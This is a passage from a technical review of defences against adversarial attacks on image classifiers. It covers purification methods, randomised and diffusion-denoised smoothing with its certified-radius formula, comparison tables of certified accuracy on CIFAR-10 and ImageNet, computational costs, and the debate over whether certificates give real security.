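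The table lists what researchers have measured. The baselines differ between rows, so the gains cannot be compared with one another. Results are for CIFAR-10 unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Training attack | Unseen attack | Strength of test | Accuracy | Gain over matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$, 1 | AutoAttack | 19.2% | +19.2 over ordinary training |
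| Adversarial training | $l_\infty$ | Warps | Standard warping attack | 4.8% | +4.8 over ordinary training |
| PAT, AlexNet | LPIPS | Union of four | AutoAttack for the norms | 27.8% | +26.8 over $l_\infty$ training |
| Convolutional stem, ImageNet | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$, 2 | AutoAttack | 48.4% | +10.4 over patch stem |
| Convolutional stem, ImageNet | $l_\infty$ | $l_1$, 75 | AutoAttack | 24.5% | +9.6 over patch stem |
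| DiffPure, ordinary classifier | None | $l_1$, 12 | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | 44.3% | +44.3 over no purifier |
| DiffPure, ordinary classifier | None | $l_2$, 1 | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | 60.8% | +60.8 over no purifier |
| DiffPure, ordinary classifier | None | Warps | Original test only | 55.0% | +55.0 over no purifier |
| ADBM, ordinary classifier | $l_\infty$ | $l_1$, 12 | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | 49.6% | +5.3 over DiffPure |
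| ADBM, ordinary classifier | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$, 1 | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | 63.3% | +2.5 over DiffPure |
| AToP, ordinary classifier | One-step | $l_2$, 1 | PGD with EOT, identity gradient | 68.8% | +5.7 over no fine-tuning |
| AToP, ordinary classifier | One-step | Warps | Original test only | 56.4% | No figure |
| Blau and colleagues, ordinary classifier | None | $l_2$, 1 | PGD with EOT | 50.8% | No figure |
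| DiffPure, ADBM or AToP with a robust classifier | $l_\infty$ | $l_1$, $l_2$ or warps | No figure | No figure | No figure |

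## Guaranteed robustness from denoising noisy copies

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction, whereas robust accuracy is measured with attacks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that one counterexample within the radius refutes a certified claim, while a claim of 60% robust accuracy already allows for failures. Denoisers can help provide this guarantee through randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label.

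### The radius formula

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. Take any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If f gives one label to the noisy copies with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an $l_2$ length below

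$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority label. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p.

The proof is based on the classifier that an attack would hurt most. Suppose the attacker changes the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that f gives the majority label to at least a share p of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that meet this condition, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. After the attack, this classifier still gives the label a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ of the votes, which is more than half if δ is shorter than R. Every other classifier that meets the condition keeps at least that share. The guarantee therefore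 holds for any such f and any δ shorter than R, regardless of what the attacker knows or whether the gradients are useful.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. After an attack with an $l_2$ length of 0.5, the label would still get at least 63% of the votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote share alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender runs the classifier on N noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p, typically with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bound is wrong. If N is 10,000 and every copy gets the same label, the bound is 0.9993 and R is 3.2σ. Raising N to 100,000 increases R only to 3.8σ, so with σ = 0.25 even a perfect classifier could not get a certified radius above about 0.95.

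### What the radius covers in other norms

A radius of 0.58 covers the usual $l_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but it covers much less of the usual budgets in other norms. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) converts an $l_2$ radius to $l_\infty$ by dividing it by the square root of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, 0.58 becomes 0.0105, or about 2.7/255, a third of the usual budget. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, it becomes 0.4/255. The guaranteed $l_1$ radius is also only 0.58, compared with a usual budget of 12.

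Large patches are far outside the guarantee. Turning a patch of 5 by 5 pixels from black to white changes the image by an $l_2$ distance of 8.7. Warps also produce large $l_2$ changes, so they get no useful protection either. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) cites separate smoothing schemes designed for such changes, including DeformRS and TSS.

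A different kind of noise would not solve the $l_\infty$ problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved for a large class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable $l_\infty$ radius shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of values. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that the noise needed for a fixed $l_\infty$ radius eventually hides the image as the number of values grows. Part of this problem may be avoidable, because the similar limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) applies only to methods that use the vote share alone. That paper mentions an algorithm that uses more information and certifies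 larger radii, but takes 100 times as long.

### What the denoiser does

An ordinary classifier makes many mistakes on noisy copies, so p is low and the radius is small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead kept an existing classifier and trained a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before classification. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

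This is much easier than what earlier denoisers had to do, because the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, not undo an attack. The theorem does not cover DiffPure's predictions, because DiffPure classifies the result of a single run.

At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least that large. The same network trained on noisy images reached 52%. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 3% to 41%, compared with 45% for training on noise. The denoiser was therefore a fair substitute for training on noise with CIFAR-10's small images, but a poor one with ImageNet's larger images. Salman and colleagues could also protect a classifier whose weights they did not have,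 by training the denoiser with stand-in classifiers. This lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet by only two points.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser and did no training. They chose the diffusion step whose noise matches σ and took the model's single-step estimate of the clean image, because the full reverse process tends to add details that weren't in the original, which can change the image's class.

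On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 29.5% at 2.0. The previous best at 0.5 was 57%. On CIFAR-10, they certified 63.0% at 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0. However, some of the improvement came from strong classifiers trained on extra data. When they used a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 0.5 was 55.7%, less than the 60.4% that an earlier method achieved without a denoiser or extra data. Fine-tuning that classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

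### Does training the denoiser for the task help?

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) compares the same type of classifier with and without a denoiser, a comparison missing from most work on denoisers. Jeong and Shin also fine-tuned the denoiser so that the fixed classifier would label its outputs correctly. If two noisy copies of an image got the same wrong label, the training pushed their predictions apart, which makes confident mistakes less common. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

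| System | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise, no denoiser | 69.9% | 45.9% | 24.4% |
| The same, with a penalty for inconsistent answers | 67.7% | 49.2% | 31.2% |
| Off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser | 75.3% | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned denoiser | 75.1% | 53.3% | 32.5% |
| Fine-tuned classifier behind off-the-shelf denoiser | 76.0% | 52.7% | 32.4% |
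| Both fine-tuned | 75.2% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

The denoiser clearly beats plain training on noise, but it beats the better training method mainly on clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the denoiser adds 2.7 points at a radius of 0.5, about as much as fine-tuning the classifier does, and fine-tuning both adds almost nothing more.

Specialising a denoiser too narrowly can lower the classifier's accuracy. When Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier got 60.1% of its denoised images right. With a model trained on the full range of noise levels, the classifier got 72.3% right at the same σ.

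### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training can raise certified accuracy without any denoiser. SmoothAdv, the method in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), attacks the smoothed classifier during training and trains on images that mislead its vote over noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, it certified 57.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 38.3% at 1.0, compared with 43% and 22% for training on noise. At a radius of 1.0, it also beat the off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser by six percentage points.

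Two later methods combine adversarial training with a diffusion denoiser. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the classifier on attacked versions of denoised images. They use only images whose denoised copies all keep the right label, since otherwise the classifier would learn to call a dog a cat. Without that restriction, training failed and certified accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing.

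On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues achieved 39.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0, compared with Carlini and colleagues' 29.5%, and used a smaller classifier. Because the classifiers and their training data differed, a test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0 better shows the method's effect. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images, the method raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 28.1% to 32.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 54.4% to 48.1%.

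Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead adjust random noise so that the denoised image misleads the classifier, then train the classifier on the result. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 57.0% to 62.8% at a radius of 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at 1.0, compared with training on ordinary noise. SmoothAdv with extra data did better at 0.25 (74.9%, compared with 69.6%) but worse at 1.0 (39.6%). Combining denoising with adversarial training therefore seems to help most at large radii. However, the SmoothAdv figures come from another paper, and Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 500 images.

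The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet.

| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 45% | 28% |
| Off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Denoiser and adversarial fine-tuning, Jang and colleagues | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| Denoiser and adversarial noise, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% |

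The last row has the highest figures, but it comes from only 100 images, so each percentage point is one image. Every row uses the best σ for each radius, so no single system achieves a whole row. For example, Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% is for σ = 0.25, which certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The guarantee still holds if that choice is provably constant around the image. The single system certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 17.0% of ImageNet images at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. These figures are more realistic for a defender who has to use one system for everything.

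*DiffSmooth* (2023) examines whether a diffusion model can help a smoothed classifier that is already robustly trained. It reports higher certified robustness than eight earlier methods. But it also adds a second round of smoothing after the denoiser, so the gain does not measure the effect of the denoiser alone.

### Costs

Certifying an image takes thousands of runs, one for each noisy copy. Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies, and 23 seconds for their own method. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies, often about 100. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote instead of running every copy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification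 almost ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a formula.

Clean accuracy falls as σ rises. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 97.9% accurate without smoothing, 88.1% with σ = 0.25 and 49.5% with σ = 1.0. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) calls this a steep trade-off and notes that smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks.

The drawback of smoothing is clearest at the usual $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255, where its guarantees cover few images. On CIFAR-10, an $l_2$ certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover that budget, and Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% of images at 1.75. Adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a certificate gives a lower bound on robustness and an attack gives an upper bound.

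### Do the guarantees matter in practice?

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification is still worthwhile. It treats resistance to small $\ell_p$ changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical systems, and certification as a way to end the cycle in which new attacks break each defence. The history of denoisers supports this second argument, since many lost most of their reported robustness when they were attacked properly.

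Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that nearby images get the same label, but not that the label is right. A useless classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75 would get a certificate for every image. An attacked image can also get a certificate for the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use published radii to learn where not to search, and can switch to rotations or another norm.

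The objection about wrong labels doesn't undermine the accuracies above, which count only correct answers. It matters more in use, when nobody knows the right answer. Even then, if the attacker cannot exceed a known $l_2$ budget and the received image's certified radius is larger than that budget, the original image would have got the same label, though that label may be wrong. The objection about other kinds of change is harder to answer, because few real attackers are limited by an $l_2$ budget.

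Another dispute concerns the small chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes even a rate below 0.1% as unacceptable for security-critical uses, and instead builds networks with a proven limit on how quickly their outputs can change as the input changes. These guarantees require neither random sampling nor a denoiser.
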